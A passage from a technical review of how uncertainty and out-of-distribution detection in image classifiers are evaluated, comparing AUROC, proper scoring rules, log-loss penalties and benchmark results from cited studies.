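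### Perfect separation with almost no uncertainty

Suppose a three-class classifier has an entropy of 0.0001 on every known input and 0.0002 on every unseen one. Every unseen input scores higher than every known one, so the AUROC is 100% and the false-positive rate at 95% true positives is zero. Yet if the other two classes share the remaining probability equally, the classifier gives its top class a probability of 99.9993% on known inputs and 99.998% on unseen ones, such as a zebra it labels a horse. Its uniform-target log-loss on the unseen inputs is 7.84, where the minimum is 1.10.

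A second classifier gives a uniform prediction for every unseen input and for the blurriest 10% of known inputs, and is confident on the other 90% of known inputs. Its uniform-target log-loss on unseen inputs is perfect, but its AUROC is 95% because the blurry photographs get the same uncertainty score as the unseen inputs. Judged by separation alone, the classifier that is nearly certain about zebras is better.

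A defender of separation can answer that the first classifier makes an excellent alarm. Its operators could set the threshold just above 0.0001 using only known inputs, and the alarm would then catch every input from an unseen class. This is a good answer when a machine applies the threshold, but it doesn't help a doctor who reads "99.998%" on a screen and skips the second opinion.

A threshold that works at one site may also not work at another. Suppose a classifier's entropies in one hospital are 0.1 on known diseases and 0.2 on unseen ones, while a different scanner in a second hospital raises them to 0.3 and 0.4. The AUROC is 100% in each hospital, but it falls to 75% when the two hospitals' scans are pooled with equal numbers of each kind, because unseen diseases in the first hospital have lower entropy than known ones in the second. Evaluators who test each site separately won't notice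 the drop.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it captures only part of how a detector ranks inputs. One detector might rank 90% of unseen inputs above every known input and the other 10% below every known input. Another might rank every unseen input above 90% of the known inputs and below the rest. Both have an AUROC of 90%. But to catch 95% of unseen inputs, the first has to flag every known input, while the second has to flag only 10% of them.

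Neither number depends on how common unseen inputs are. This makes results comparable between test sets, but it can make a detector look more useful than it is. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unseen, the second detector catches 95 of those 100 and wrongly flags 990 known inputs, so about 9% of its alarms are correct.

### Which measure of disagreement separates best

Many detectors use the disagreement between several predictions for the same input, such as those from an ensemble of networks. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive a measure of this disagreement from any proper scoring rule. They treat each network's prediction as a possible true distribution. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is the average amount by which the expected loss would fall if the forecaster knew which distribution was true and reported it instead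 of the ensemble's average.

With log-loss, the result is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. With the Brier score, it is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. The third version uses zero-one loss, a proper but not strictly proper loss that is one when the class predicted as most likely is wrong and zero otherwise.

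The table applies the three measures to two networks' predictions for a zebra. In the first case, both networks assign horse the highest probability, 0.98 in one and 0.60 in the other, and split the rest evenly between cat and dog. The second case uses the earlier pair of networks, where one assigns 90% to horse and the other assigns 90% to dog.

| Epistemic measure | Both favour horse | Horse against dog |
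|---|---|---|
| Log-loss (mutual information) | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Brier | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Zero-one | 0 | 0.43 |

The zero-one measure ignores differences in confidence between networks that agree on the most likely class. None of the three measures treats a uniform prediction as ideal. If every network gave the zebra a probability of one third for each animal, all three would be zero, their lowest value, although the uniform-target log-loss would be perfect.

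Hofman and his co-authors trained a ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. They got several predictions per image from an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, or a Laplace approximation, which samples weights close to the trained ones. They took the OOD images from CIFAR-100, Places365 (photographs of scenes) and the house-number collection. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs.

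| OOD images | Predictions from | Log-loss | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 82.9 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 84.5 | 83.6 | 80.8 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 83.7 | 82.8 | 71.4 |
| Places365 | Ensemble | 85.6 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 86.3 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| House numbers | Dropout | 83.5 | 83.0 | 70.1 |
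| House numbers | Ensemble | 87.2 | 86.8 | 77.6 |
| House numbers | Laplace | 86.5 | 85.6 | 82.6 |

The log-loss measure is best in every row, by at most 1.3 points over the Brier measure and by about 4 to 13 points over the zero-one measure. A later paper, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, reports the same CIFAR-10 numbers, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

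The later paper also reports results for classifiers trained on ImageNet and on photographs of food, and the log-loss measure again ranks first throughout. The order of the other two varies. For an ImageNet classifier with dropout and house numbers as the OOD images, the log-loss measure has an AUROC of 96.9%, the zero-one measure 85.7% and the Brier measure 58.0%. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the log-loss measure may do well because log-loss penalizes overconfident predictions.

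### The *probly* benchmark

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a software package for uncertainty estimation and use it to compare a plain network with 23 other methods. They further trained a ResNet50 that started with ImageNet weights, then tested it on two "near" collections, whose classes should resemble ImageNet's, and two "far" ones. The near collections are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from the classes most easily confused with ImageNet's. The far ones are iNaturalist and a set of textures. They used equal numbers of known and OOD images, and scored each method with the epistemic measure from its original paper. These are some of the average AUROCs over three runs, in percent.

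| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 78.8 | 80.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| DDU | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| Posterior network | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Credal methods represent uncertainty by a set of possible predictions, while most of the others, including deep ensembles, use a probability distribution over possible predictions. The two credal methods have the best results in both columns, but improve on the plain network by only about 3 points on the near collections and 5 on the far ones. Even the best AUROC, 82.8%, does not determine the false-positive rate, which could be anywhere from about 13% to 100% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

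The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of method. Hofman, Damke and their co-authors rescored the same trained models with the three measures from the 2025 papers and got the following AUROCs on NINCO.

| Method | Log-loss | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 87.0 | 75.8 | 80.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.9 | 78.7 | 78.0 |
| SNGP | 82.2 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| BatchEnsemble | 81.8 | 78.7 | 55.0 |

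Laplace beats the deep ensemble under the log-loss and zero-one measures but loses to it under the Brier measure. SNGP, a single network designed to detect how far an input is from its training data, drops from 82.2% to little better than guessing. The log-loss measure had the highest AUROC for almost every method and dataset, which supports the 2025 result on new models, although the two teams share three researchers.

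Hofman and colleagues attribute the zero-one measure's poor results to ties. The measure is exactly zero whenever all the predictions favour the same class, which happens for most inputs, known or unseen. If the predictions agree on 95% of known inputs and 80% of unseen ones, the AUROC can't exceed 58%, even if every unseen input with a nonzero score ranks above every known one.

### The kind of shift affects the result

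Hofman and colleagues (2025) warn that the AUROC depends on both the uncertainty measure and the kind of shift being tested. They caution against treating the success of mutual information as universal, because new classes, distorted images, and near and far datasets each differ from the training data in their own way. The Neyman–Pearson argument leads to the same caution, because the best score depends on the unseen inputs.

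In the *probly* results, the deep ensemble with the log-loss measure has an AUROC of 71.7% on SSB-hard, 84.9% on NINCO, 82.5% on textures and 81.5% on iNaturalist. The same networks and measure thus give results that span 13 points, more than twice the ensemble's largest lead over the plain network in the near and far averages. NINCO is labelled a near collection, but it is easier than both far ones, and averaging it with SSB-hard hides this.

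Whether a method appears to help can depend on the test collection. DDU, which needs only one slightly modified network, scores almost 10 points worse than the plain network on the near collections but 2 points better on the far ones. An evaluator would recommend DDU after testing only on iNaturalist and textures, but reject it after testing only on SSB-hard and NINCO.

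## Whether confident errors should cost without limit

An AUROC can't fall below zero, so a single zebra has little effect on it in a large test, however sure the classifier is that it's a horse. The same zebra can raise the average uniform-target log-loss, L, by any amount. Researchers disagree about whether a score should allow this, and the usual arguments assume that one of the listed outcomes is true.

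### Growth with the logits

The growth is easiest to see in the logit form of the loss given earlier,

L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ.

The first term, often called logsumexp, is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K. L therefore lies between the gap and the gap plus log K, where the gap is the largest logit minus the average logit. With ten classes, L exceeds the gap by at most 2.30, and the formula does not limit the gap.

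Suppose one of ten logits is m and the other nine are 0. Then L = log(eᵐ + 9) − m/10, which approaches 0.9m as m grows. With K classes, L approaches (1 − 1/K)m. The table also gives the entropy and the Brier score, with the unseen class counted as an extra outcome of probability zero.

| Top logit m | Top probability | L | Entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
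| 5 | 0.943 | 4.56 | 0.34 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 9.00 | 0.004 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 18.00 | 0.000 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 36.00 | 0.000 | 2.00 |

Entropy and the Brier score have almost reached their worst values by m = 10. Beyond that, each unit of logit adds about 0.9 to the loss L. Between m = 20 and m = 40, L doubles, while the top probability rises by less than two parts in a hundred million.

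### Growth with distance from the training data

Logits this large do occur. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident as its input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. This is the theorem behind the earlier case for a reject class. It has three conditions:

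- Every logit is linear, up to a constant, within each of finitely many regions. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations satisfy this.
- No two classes have the same linear part in any region.
- The inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The proof scales an input x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the ray αx can't return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. There, the logit of class k is αsₖ + aₖ, where the slope sₖ depends on the direction of x and aₖ is a constant. The class with the largest slope eventually has the highest logit, by a margin that grows with α. The theorem is limited to "almost any" direction because two slopes can tie, though only in a negligible set of directions.

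Putting these logits into the formula for L gives

L(αx) ≈ α(s_max − s̄) + (a_top − ā),

where s̄ and ā are averages over the classes and a_top belongs to the class with the steepest slope. The loss therefore grows in proportion to distance. If cat, dog and horse have slopes of 2, 1 and 0 and no constants, L is 10 at α = 10 and 20 at α = 20.

L can also grow without limit when the confidence doesn't approach 1. With slopes of 1, 1 and 0, the first two classes share the probability equally however far out the input is, but L rises by 1/3 for every unit of α. L stays bounded only if all K slopes are equal. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this growth, because dividing the logits by T only divides the growth rate by T.

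Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. These networks' logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink as the squared distance to each training point grows. Far from the data, every logit approaches zero, so the prediction approaches uniform and L approaches log K. The theorem also doesn't cover a ReLU network that rescales its last internal features to a fixed length, because its final weights limit how large its logits can be.

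For photographs, whose pixel values have a limited range, L has a maximum, but it depends on the network and may be very high. To find how much scaling makes a network overconfident, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. They then clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1 and counted the images on which confidence was still above 95%. Their training method, ACET, searches around each noise image for the most confident prediction and lowers that confidence.

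| Trained on | Median scaling, plain | Median scaling, ACET | Over 95% after cutting back, plain | Over 95% after cutting back, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET usually delays the overconfidence but never removes it, as the theorem predicts. The last two columns are more worrying for image classifiers, because the plain networks remain confident on nearly all of the images even after their values are clipped to the valid range.

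Small changes to an image can have a similar effect. On ordinary noise, the plain CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 0.825. When Hein and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence, the average rose to 1.000 to three decimals. They didn't report L, but these averages imply it was at least 3.6 on the ordinary noise and 8.8 on the altered noise.

Training on L doesn't prevent the growth. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022) trained a network on a two-dimensional toy problem, using Outlier Exposure with outliers drawn from a square around the data. The network's uncertainty estimates were sensible near the training data but overconfident farther out.

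### How clipping changes the reported average

Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so an extreme prediction can become *one-hot*, with exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. When a class's logit is a little over 100 below the largest one in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 745 below it in 64-bit arithmetic, its softmax probability rounds to zero and L becomes infinite.

Programmers avoid an infinite loss by clipping, which sets a minimum probability slightly above zero. The *log_loss* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, clips every probability to the range from eps to 1 − eps, where eps is the machine precision of the probabilities' number format, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 64-bit ones. The loss for a confident wrong answer on a known class is therefore at most 15.9 with 32-bit numbers and 36.0 with 64-bit ones.

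The function needs a true label, so it can't score a zebra directly. An evaluator can get L by entering each zebra K times, once with each known label, and averaging the losses. A one-hot prediction over ten classes gives nine of the labels a probability of zero, which the function clips, so L is 0.9 × 15.9 = 14.3 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.9 × 36.0 = 32.4 in 64-bit.

Clipping also affects predictions that aren't one-hot. With one logit of 20 and nine of 0, each of the nine small probabilities is 2 × 10⁻⁹. A 32-bit number can easily represent this value, but it is below the 32-bit eps, so clipping lowers L from 18.0 to 14.3. With a top logit of 50, the exact L is 45.0, and clipping lowers it to 14.3 with the 32-bit eps or 32.4 with the 64-bit eps.

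Suppose two classifiers make predictions on the same 1,000 inputs from unseen classes. Classifier E gives a uniform prediction on 900 of them and a one-hot prediction on the other 100. Classifier F assigns a probability of 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others on all 1,000.

| Average over 1,000 inputs | Classifier E | Classifier F |
|---|---|---|
| L, clipped at 32-bit precision | 3.51 | 4.15 |
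| L, clipped at 64-bit precision | 5.32 | 4.15 |
| L, no clipping | infinite | 4.15 |
| Entropy | 2.07 | 0.50 |

In 64-bit arithmetic, E's 100 one-hot predictions add 3,244 to the total and its 900 uniform ones add 2,072, so a tenth of the inputs accounts for 61% of the score. E scores better than F in 32-bit arithmetic but worse in 64-bit, with no change to either classifier. E scores much better than F on entropy because a one-hot prediction can score no worse than zero.

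Computing L from the logits avoids clipping and gives the same answer in either format, apart from small rounding errors. But it also removes any limit on how much the largest logits can raise the average. If E's 100 one-hot predictions each came from a top logit of 200, L would be 180 for each and the average would be 20.07, while the median would stay at 2.30 however extreme those predictions were. An evaluator who reports L should therefore state how the program handles small probabilities, and give the median or the share of inputs above some value alongside the mean.

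### Arguments for an unlimited penalty

On a known class, an infinite log-loss means that the forecaster gave zero probability to the class that turned out to be correct. Such a mistake is hard to correct later because Bayes' rule multiplies a probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, and zero times any factor is zero. For example, a hospital that gives a disease zero probability after the first scan will still give it zero after ten more.

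Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, allow a regular scoring rule to be infinite only when the forecast gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred. An honest forecaster who gives zero probability only to outcomes that cannot occur will therefore never receive the infinite penalty.

Bounded scores penalize confident errors much less than unbounded ones do. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares imaginary forecasts for a football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. The table gives its scores as losses, with the Brier score halved to run from 0 to 1.

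| Win, draw, loss | Brier (halved) | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 55%, 45%, 0% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 1.00 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, the forecaster who was wrongly certain of a draw receives only three times the penalty of the one who had no opinion, and three sensible forecasts could make up for the error. Under log-loss, the penalty for that error is infinite, so no number of good forecasts could offset it.

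The first two rows illustrate the other main argument, which is about locality. Both forecasters gave Brazil 50%, so their log-losses are equal. The second forecaster gets a better Brier score for dividing the remaining probability more evenly between two results that didn't happen. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should matter when judging a scientist's conclusions. Log-loss is the only strictly proper score that is local, so anyone who accepts this argument must also accept the unlimited penalty.

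Gneiting and Raftery consider Bernardo's premise debatable. They point out that atmospheric scientists have proposed scores that give credit for near misses. A forecast of 19 degrees is more useful than one of 5 when the actual temperature is 20.

The locality argument for log-loss also fails when there are only two outcomes. The probability of one then determines the probability of the other, so every score is local, including the Brier score. Part of the loss for the forecast over K + 1 outcomes scores a two-outcome forecast of whether the class is known or unseen, so locality gives no reason to prefer log-loss for that part.

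### Arguments for a ceiling

Critics of log-loss object to its sensitivity to tiny probabilities. In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, van der Lende, Lino Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025) compare models under distribution shift. They warn that the negative log-likelihood, though proper, can overemphasize tail probabilities, and they report calibration error beside it. They take the warning from earlier work and don't test it.

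Gneiting and Raftery describe a result, due to Mark Schervish, that makes the complaint precise. A two-outcome forecast serves many people, each of whom takes a precaution when the probability of the event exceeds a personal threshold q. The threshold is low for someone who would suffer far more from a missed event than from a needless precaution. Under mild conditions, every proper score adds up the losses from such decisions, and the scores differ only in the weight w(q) they give to each threshold. If the forecast was p and the event happened, the penalty is

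∫ₚ¹ (1 − q) w(q) dq.

The Brier score weights every threshold equally, so its penalty is proportional to (1 − p)² and has a maximum. Log-loss weights each threshold q by 1/(q(1 − q)), so the integral becomes ∫ₚ¹ dq/q = −log p. The weight near q = 0 is so large that the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero.

If a forecaster gives an event one chance in a million and it happens, two thirds of the log-loss comes from people whose threshold for acting is below 1%. Under the Brier score, they account for about 2% of the loss. Someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom is in this group, so log-loss suits them better. Someone sorting holiday photographs has a threshold nearer to 50%, so log-loss would mostly measure differences that never affect what they do. Hofman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for selective prediction, where a classifier may decline to answer. They find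 that the scoring rule used to measure uncertainty should ideally match the task's loss. Their OOD results don't support an unlimited penalty. The measure based on log-loss did best, but that measure is the mutual information, which can't exceed log K.

*Prediction Competitions*, a blog post about an early contest scored by log-loss, makes the other complaint, that the loss "can be infinite and hence is never convergent". This is too strong as a general claim. If the expected loss is finite, the average over a growing test set converges to it, and clipping makes the expected loss finite. But the average can be very unreliable at realistic test-set sizes.

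Suppose one in a thousand inputs from unseen classes produces a top logit 1,000 above the other nine, and the other inputs get uniform predictions. The expected L is 3.20. A random test set of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the extreme ones, which gives an average of 2.30, a perfect score. It has a 37% chance of containing exactly one, for an average of 3.20, and a 26% chance of containing more, for an average of at least 4.10, so the same classifier could come first or last in a competition by luck. Entropy for ten classes lies between 0 and 2.30, so the standard error of its average over 1,000 inputs can't exceed 0.036.

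An early competition revealed a different problem with log scores. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes the contest, which judged probabilistic predictions in both regression and classification. In regression, the forecast for a number such as a temperature is a density, which can rise above 1 without limit, so the reward under a log score is unlimited too. Gneiting and Raftery report that the log score encouraged entrants to place artificially high densities on the target values when these were discrete. Kohonen and Suomela, who entered the contest, argued in *Lessons Learned in the Challenge* (2006) that a score sensitive to distance avoids many such problems. A class probability can't exceed 1, so classifiers can't exploit the log score in this way, and the contest is weaker evidence against log-loss for classes than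 it may first appear.

Practice is still divided between the Brier score and the log score. Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. In the Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), entrants identify animals in camera-trap photographs, some from traps at new locations. The challenge uses both scores, along with calibration error and an AUROC for detecting mistakes.

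### When no known class is the true one

These arguments about penalties all assume that the score uses the probability of the outcome that occurred. On a zebra, L uses the probabilities of ten classes, none of which is correct. A classifier that gives frog a probability of zero has permanently ruled out a wrong answer, yet L becomes infinite. The argument about irreversible zeros therefore doesn't support L, and if anything counts against it. Locality doesn't support L either, because L depends on all K probabilities.

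Kristiadi and colleagues offer an interpretation under which both arguments would hold. They enter each outlier in the data K times, once with each known label, on the intuition that the network should be "maximally confused" about it. L is then an ordinary log-loss, up to a constant factor, and a classifier that gives frog zero probability is wrong about the entry labelled "frog". But that entry exists only because the researchers added it, and they call the step a heuristic. It justifies using L in Bayesian training, but it doesn't show that giving frog zero probability is wrong for a real zebra.

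L's steady slope remains a reason to train with it, but an evaluator who only reports a number doesn't need a slope.

The argument about zeros does support scoring the probability of an event that happens on every unseen class, which is that the classifier's top prediction is wrong. The classifier gives this event probability 1 − p_max, where p_max is the maximum predicted probability, so the log-loss is −log(1 − p_max). This is the modified NLPD of Meronen and colleagues, apart from a constant that sets the uniform prediction to zero. An infinite score now means that the classifier gave zero probability to being wrong and was wrong. The score also doesn't penalise the classifier for ruling out frog.

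Even so, this event has only two outcomes, right or wrong, so a bounded score is just as local and proper. The Brier score for it is 2p_max². The choice between a bounded and an unbounded score again depends on the confidence threshold for acting. A doctor who skips the second reading at 99% confidence will also skip it at 99.9999%, so the extra penalty corresponds to no extra harm in that clinic. But if a machine acts without review only above 99.999%, the same difference in confidence determines whether the patient's case gets reviewed.

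The argument about zeros applies most directly to a classifier with an "unknown" output. If the classifier sets that output to r = 0 for a zebra, it has ruled out the true outcome, so −log r is infinite, as in the football match. An unlimited penalty is easier to defend here than in any other case involving unseen classes, provided the classifier could report r.

Gneiting and Raftery also give a general construction that leads to a bounded score for classifiers without such an output. It uses a distance g between outcomes that must satisfy a technical condition, and squared distances between points satisfy it. As a loss, the score is the average distance from the forecast's classes to the true outcome, minus half the average distance between two classes drawn independently from the forecast. If every pair of different outcomes is 2 apart, this is the Brier score, and the loss on a zebra is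 1 + Σ pₖ², as before.

The evaluator can instead set the distances to reflect that a zebra resembles a horse. Let the zebra be 1 away from horse and 2 away from cat and dog, with the three known animals still 2 apart. The loss on a zebra is then 1 − p_horse + Σ pₖ². Certainty that the animal is a cat has a loss of 2.00, the maximum. The lowest loss, 0.83, comes from predicting two thirds for horse and one sixth each for cat and dog. The uniform prediction is no longer ideal and has a loss of 1.00, the same as complete certainty that the zebra is a horse. People who worry about overconfidence would object to that tie, and they could break it by increasing the distance between zebra and horse, so the evaluator has to fix the distances before seeing any results.

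## Whether a good score shows that a model recognises unfamiliar inputs

If a score treats the uniform prediction as ideal, a classifier can get a perfect score without looking at its input, whether or not the score is bounded. The earlier classifier that gave every class the same probability for every photograph does this. With ten classes, its uniform-target log-loss L on unseen classes is 2.30, the best possible value, but it has learned nothing and can only guess at the known classes. The step network that Meronen and colleagues tested came close to this, with the best score on unseen classes but an accuracy near chance.

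Accuracy is enough to expose a classifier like that. But dividing a good classifier's logits by a large number can make its predictions almost uniform without reducing its accuracy. For example, if a prediction has one logit of 10 and nine of 0, dividing them all by a temperature of 1,000 leaves the most probable class unchanged, but lowers its probability from 0.9996 to 0.101 and L from 9.00 to 2.30. The AUROC can stay high as well, as it did when Yilmaz and Toraman used this temperature. Only the log-loss on known classes reveals the change, rising from 0.0004 to 2.29 in this example when the most probable class is correct.

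### Smoothing every prediction

A much smaller change can also improve L a great deal. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives its favourite class 0.999991 and each of the other nine 0.000001, so that L is 12.43. Now mix 1% of the uniform distribution into the prediction:

p′ₖ = 0.99 pₖ + 0.001.

The nine small probabilities rise to about 0.001, and L falls to 6.22. The true class of a known input keeps at least 99% of its old probability, so the ordinary log-loss rises by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01. The new maximum probability is 0.99 p_max + 0.001, which increases with the old one, so ranking inputs by maximum probability gives the same order as before.

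| Uniform share mixed in | L | Largest possible rise in known-class log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.43 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 8.28 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 6.22 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 4.15 | 0.105 |

Smoothing can even lower the log-loss on known classes, because it reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. For example, when the top-ranked class is wrong, raising the true class's probability from 0.000001 to about 0.001 cuts the loss on that input from 13.8 to 6.9.

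Suppose the classifier is equally confident about every photograph, whether its class is known or unseen, and misclassifies 5% of those from known classes. Its log-loss on known classes is 0.69. An engineer who tunes the mixture only on photographs of known classes would give the uniform distribution a weight of about 5.6%, which lowers the top class's probability to 0.95, the classifier's accuracy on those photographs. The known-class log-loss falls to 0.31, and L falls from 12.43 to 4.68. But the classifier is still as confident about unseen classes as about known ones, so its AUROC stays at 50%.

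### Recalibration and entropy on unfamiliar images

Something similar happens with real networks. In *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on AID, a collection of aerial photographs. They recalibrated each network in several ways, using 1,000 validation images from its known classes. Then they ran each network on the other dataset's test images and measured the average entropy of its predictions. They reasoned that a reliable model's predictions on such images should be as close to uniform as possible.

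Two of the methods, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, adjust the network's outputs. Isotonic regression uses a flexible function that never decreases. The researchers' own methods, M-ATTA and V-ATTA, also run the network on altered copies of the image, such as flipped or cropped versions, and combine the predictions using weights fitted to the validation images. Both limit the adjustment so that the predicted class never changes. None of the four methods changes the network's accuracy.

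| Method | Known-class log-loss, CIFAR-10 | Known-class log-loss, AID |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.236 | 0.305 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.191 | 0.262 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.192 | 0.273 |
| M-ATTA | 0.180 | 0.130 |
| V-ATTA | 0.171 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling, M-ATTA and V-ATTA had similar, favourable effects on the entropy of unfamiliar images. Isotonic regression produced the highest entropy in both tests, and so came closest to the uniform ideal, but on the aerial photographs its log-loss for known classes was about twice that of M-ATTA.

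Temperature scaling and isotonic regression use only the network's output, so they can't add information about whether an image is unfamiliar. They raise entropy because the network was overconfident, and they apply this correction to all images. M-ATTA and V-ATTA could add some information, since predictions might be less stable when an unfamiliar image is cropped. But average entropy on unfamiliar images can't confirm this, because entropy may have risen on familiar ones too.

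### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Comparing entropy on known and unseen inputs would rule out uniform smoothing as an explanation for a good score. But if a model trained on three kinds of animal gives each a probability of one third, we still can't tell from that prediction whether the photograph is a blurry picture of one of those animals or a sharp picture of a zebra, which the model wasn't trained on.

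Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, illustrated the problem with artificial data. They drew points from three Gaussian distributions, one for each class, with centres equally far apart. The classes were separate when the distributions had a spread of 1 and overlapped when the spread was 4.

At the point midway between the three centres, each class has a true probability of one third by symmetry, whatever the spread. When the spread is 1, the training data contain hardly any points near the midpoint, so it is an unfamiliar input. When the spread is 4, many training points lie nearby, so the midpoint is an ordinary but ambiguous input. A perfect classifier would predict the same probabilities in both cases, so the entropy, maximum probability and L would also be the same.

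Malinin and Gales wanted a network to output both a prediction and a measure of confidence in it. Their *prior network* outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, with one positive parameter per class. Dividing each parameter by their total gives the predicted class probabilities, and a larger total means the distribution is more concentrated around them.

With three classes, the parameters (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1) both predict one third each. The first set expresses near-certainty that one third each is right, as for a familiar but ambiguous input. The second treats every possible prediction as equally plausible. *Differential entropy*, a measure of how spread out a density is, separates them, at −4.52 for the first and −0.69 for the second. (It can be negative, so only the comparison matters.)

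In the experiment, a small prior network with 50 hidden units had low entropy on the separate clouds and high entropy elsewhere, as intended. On the overlapping clouds, its entropy was high both where the classes overlapped and far from the data. Differential entropy stayed low throughout the training region and rose outside it.

They found the same pattern with handwritten digits. They trained networks on MNIST and tested them on characters from the Omniglot collection, first without noise and then with strong random noise added in both training and testing. The table gives the AUROC for separating the digits from the other characters.

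| Network and score | No noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 100.0% | 99.8% |

On clean digits, these scores perform almost the same. When noise makes the known digits hard to read, entropy does little better than chance. The comparison is biased towards the prior network, though, because it, unlike the ordinary network and dropout, was trained on sample outliers with the flat Dirichlet as their target.

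Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, argue that using predictive entropy to detect OOD inputs misidentifies ambiguous known inputs as OOD, and that commonly used datasets with few ambiguous examples hide this problem. They built Dirty-MNIST, which adds many digits with more than one plausible label, such as a shape halfway between two numerals.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained networks on Dirty-MNIST and tested them on clothing images. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but on clothing it could take almost any value. In a separate toy problem, they compared five networks trained on the same data. All five had high entropy on ambiguous inputs, but on unfamiliar inputs the entropy of a single network might be low or high. An average over one trained network may therefore depend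 as much on the random starting point as on the method.

DDU gives each input two numbers: entropy for ambiguity and a density for unfamiliarity. The density comes from fitting one Gaussian per class to the network's internal representation of the training images. This works only if the representation places unfamiliar images away from familiar ones. With a suitably constrained network, the densities of digits and clothing didn't overlap, but with two simpler designs they did. In the *probly* benchmark, DDU did worse than a plain network on collections close to the training data.

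Their CIFAR-10 results show how little a standard benchmark reveals about the problem. These are AUROCs averaged over 25 runs.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| One network, density (DDU) | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Five networks, entropy of the average | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| Five networks, mutual information | 97.2% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

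For the five networks, the entropy of their average prediction does slightly better than mutual information on two of the three collections, although it mixes ambiguity with disagreement. CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous photographs, so the mixing does little harm. The supplement to a later version, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), lists a sample of papers on OOD detection. Many use only entropy or confidence as the score and don't address the mixing.

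In practice, models can also be uncertain about familiar inputs that are ambiguous. *Detecting Novelties with Empty Classes* (2023) trained networks to have high entropy on OOD images, but the Fashion-MNIST network was also uncertain about T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, all of which it had trained on. To avoid too many false alarms, the researchers set the entropy threshold at 0.75, compared with 0.1 for digits. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) found that scores based on distance from the training data detected OOD images well, but not ambiguous ones.

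### Uncertainty about the label

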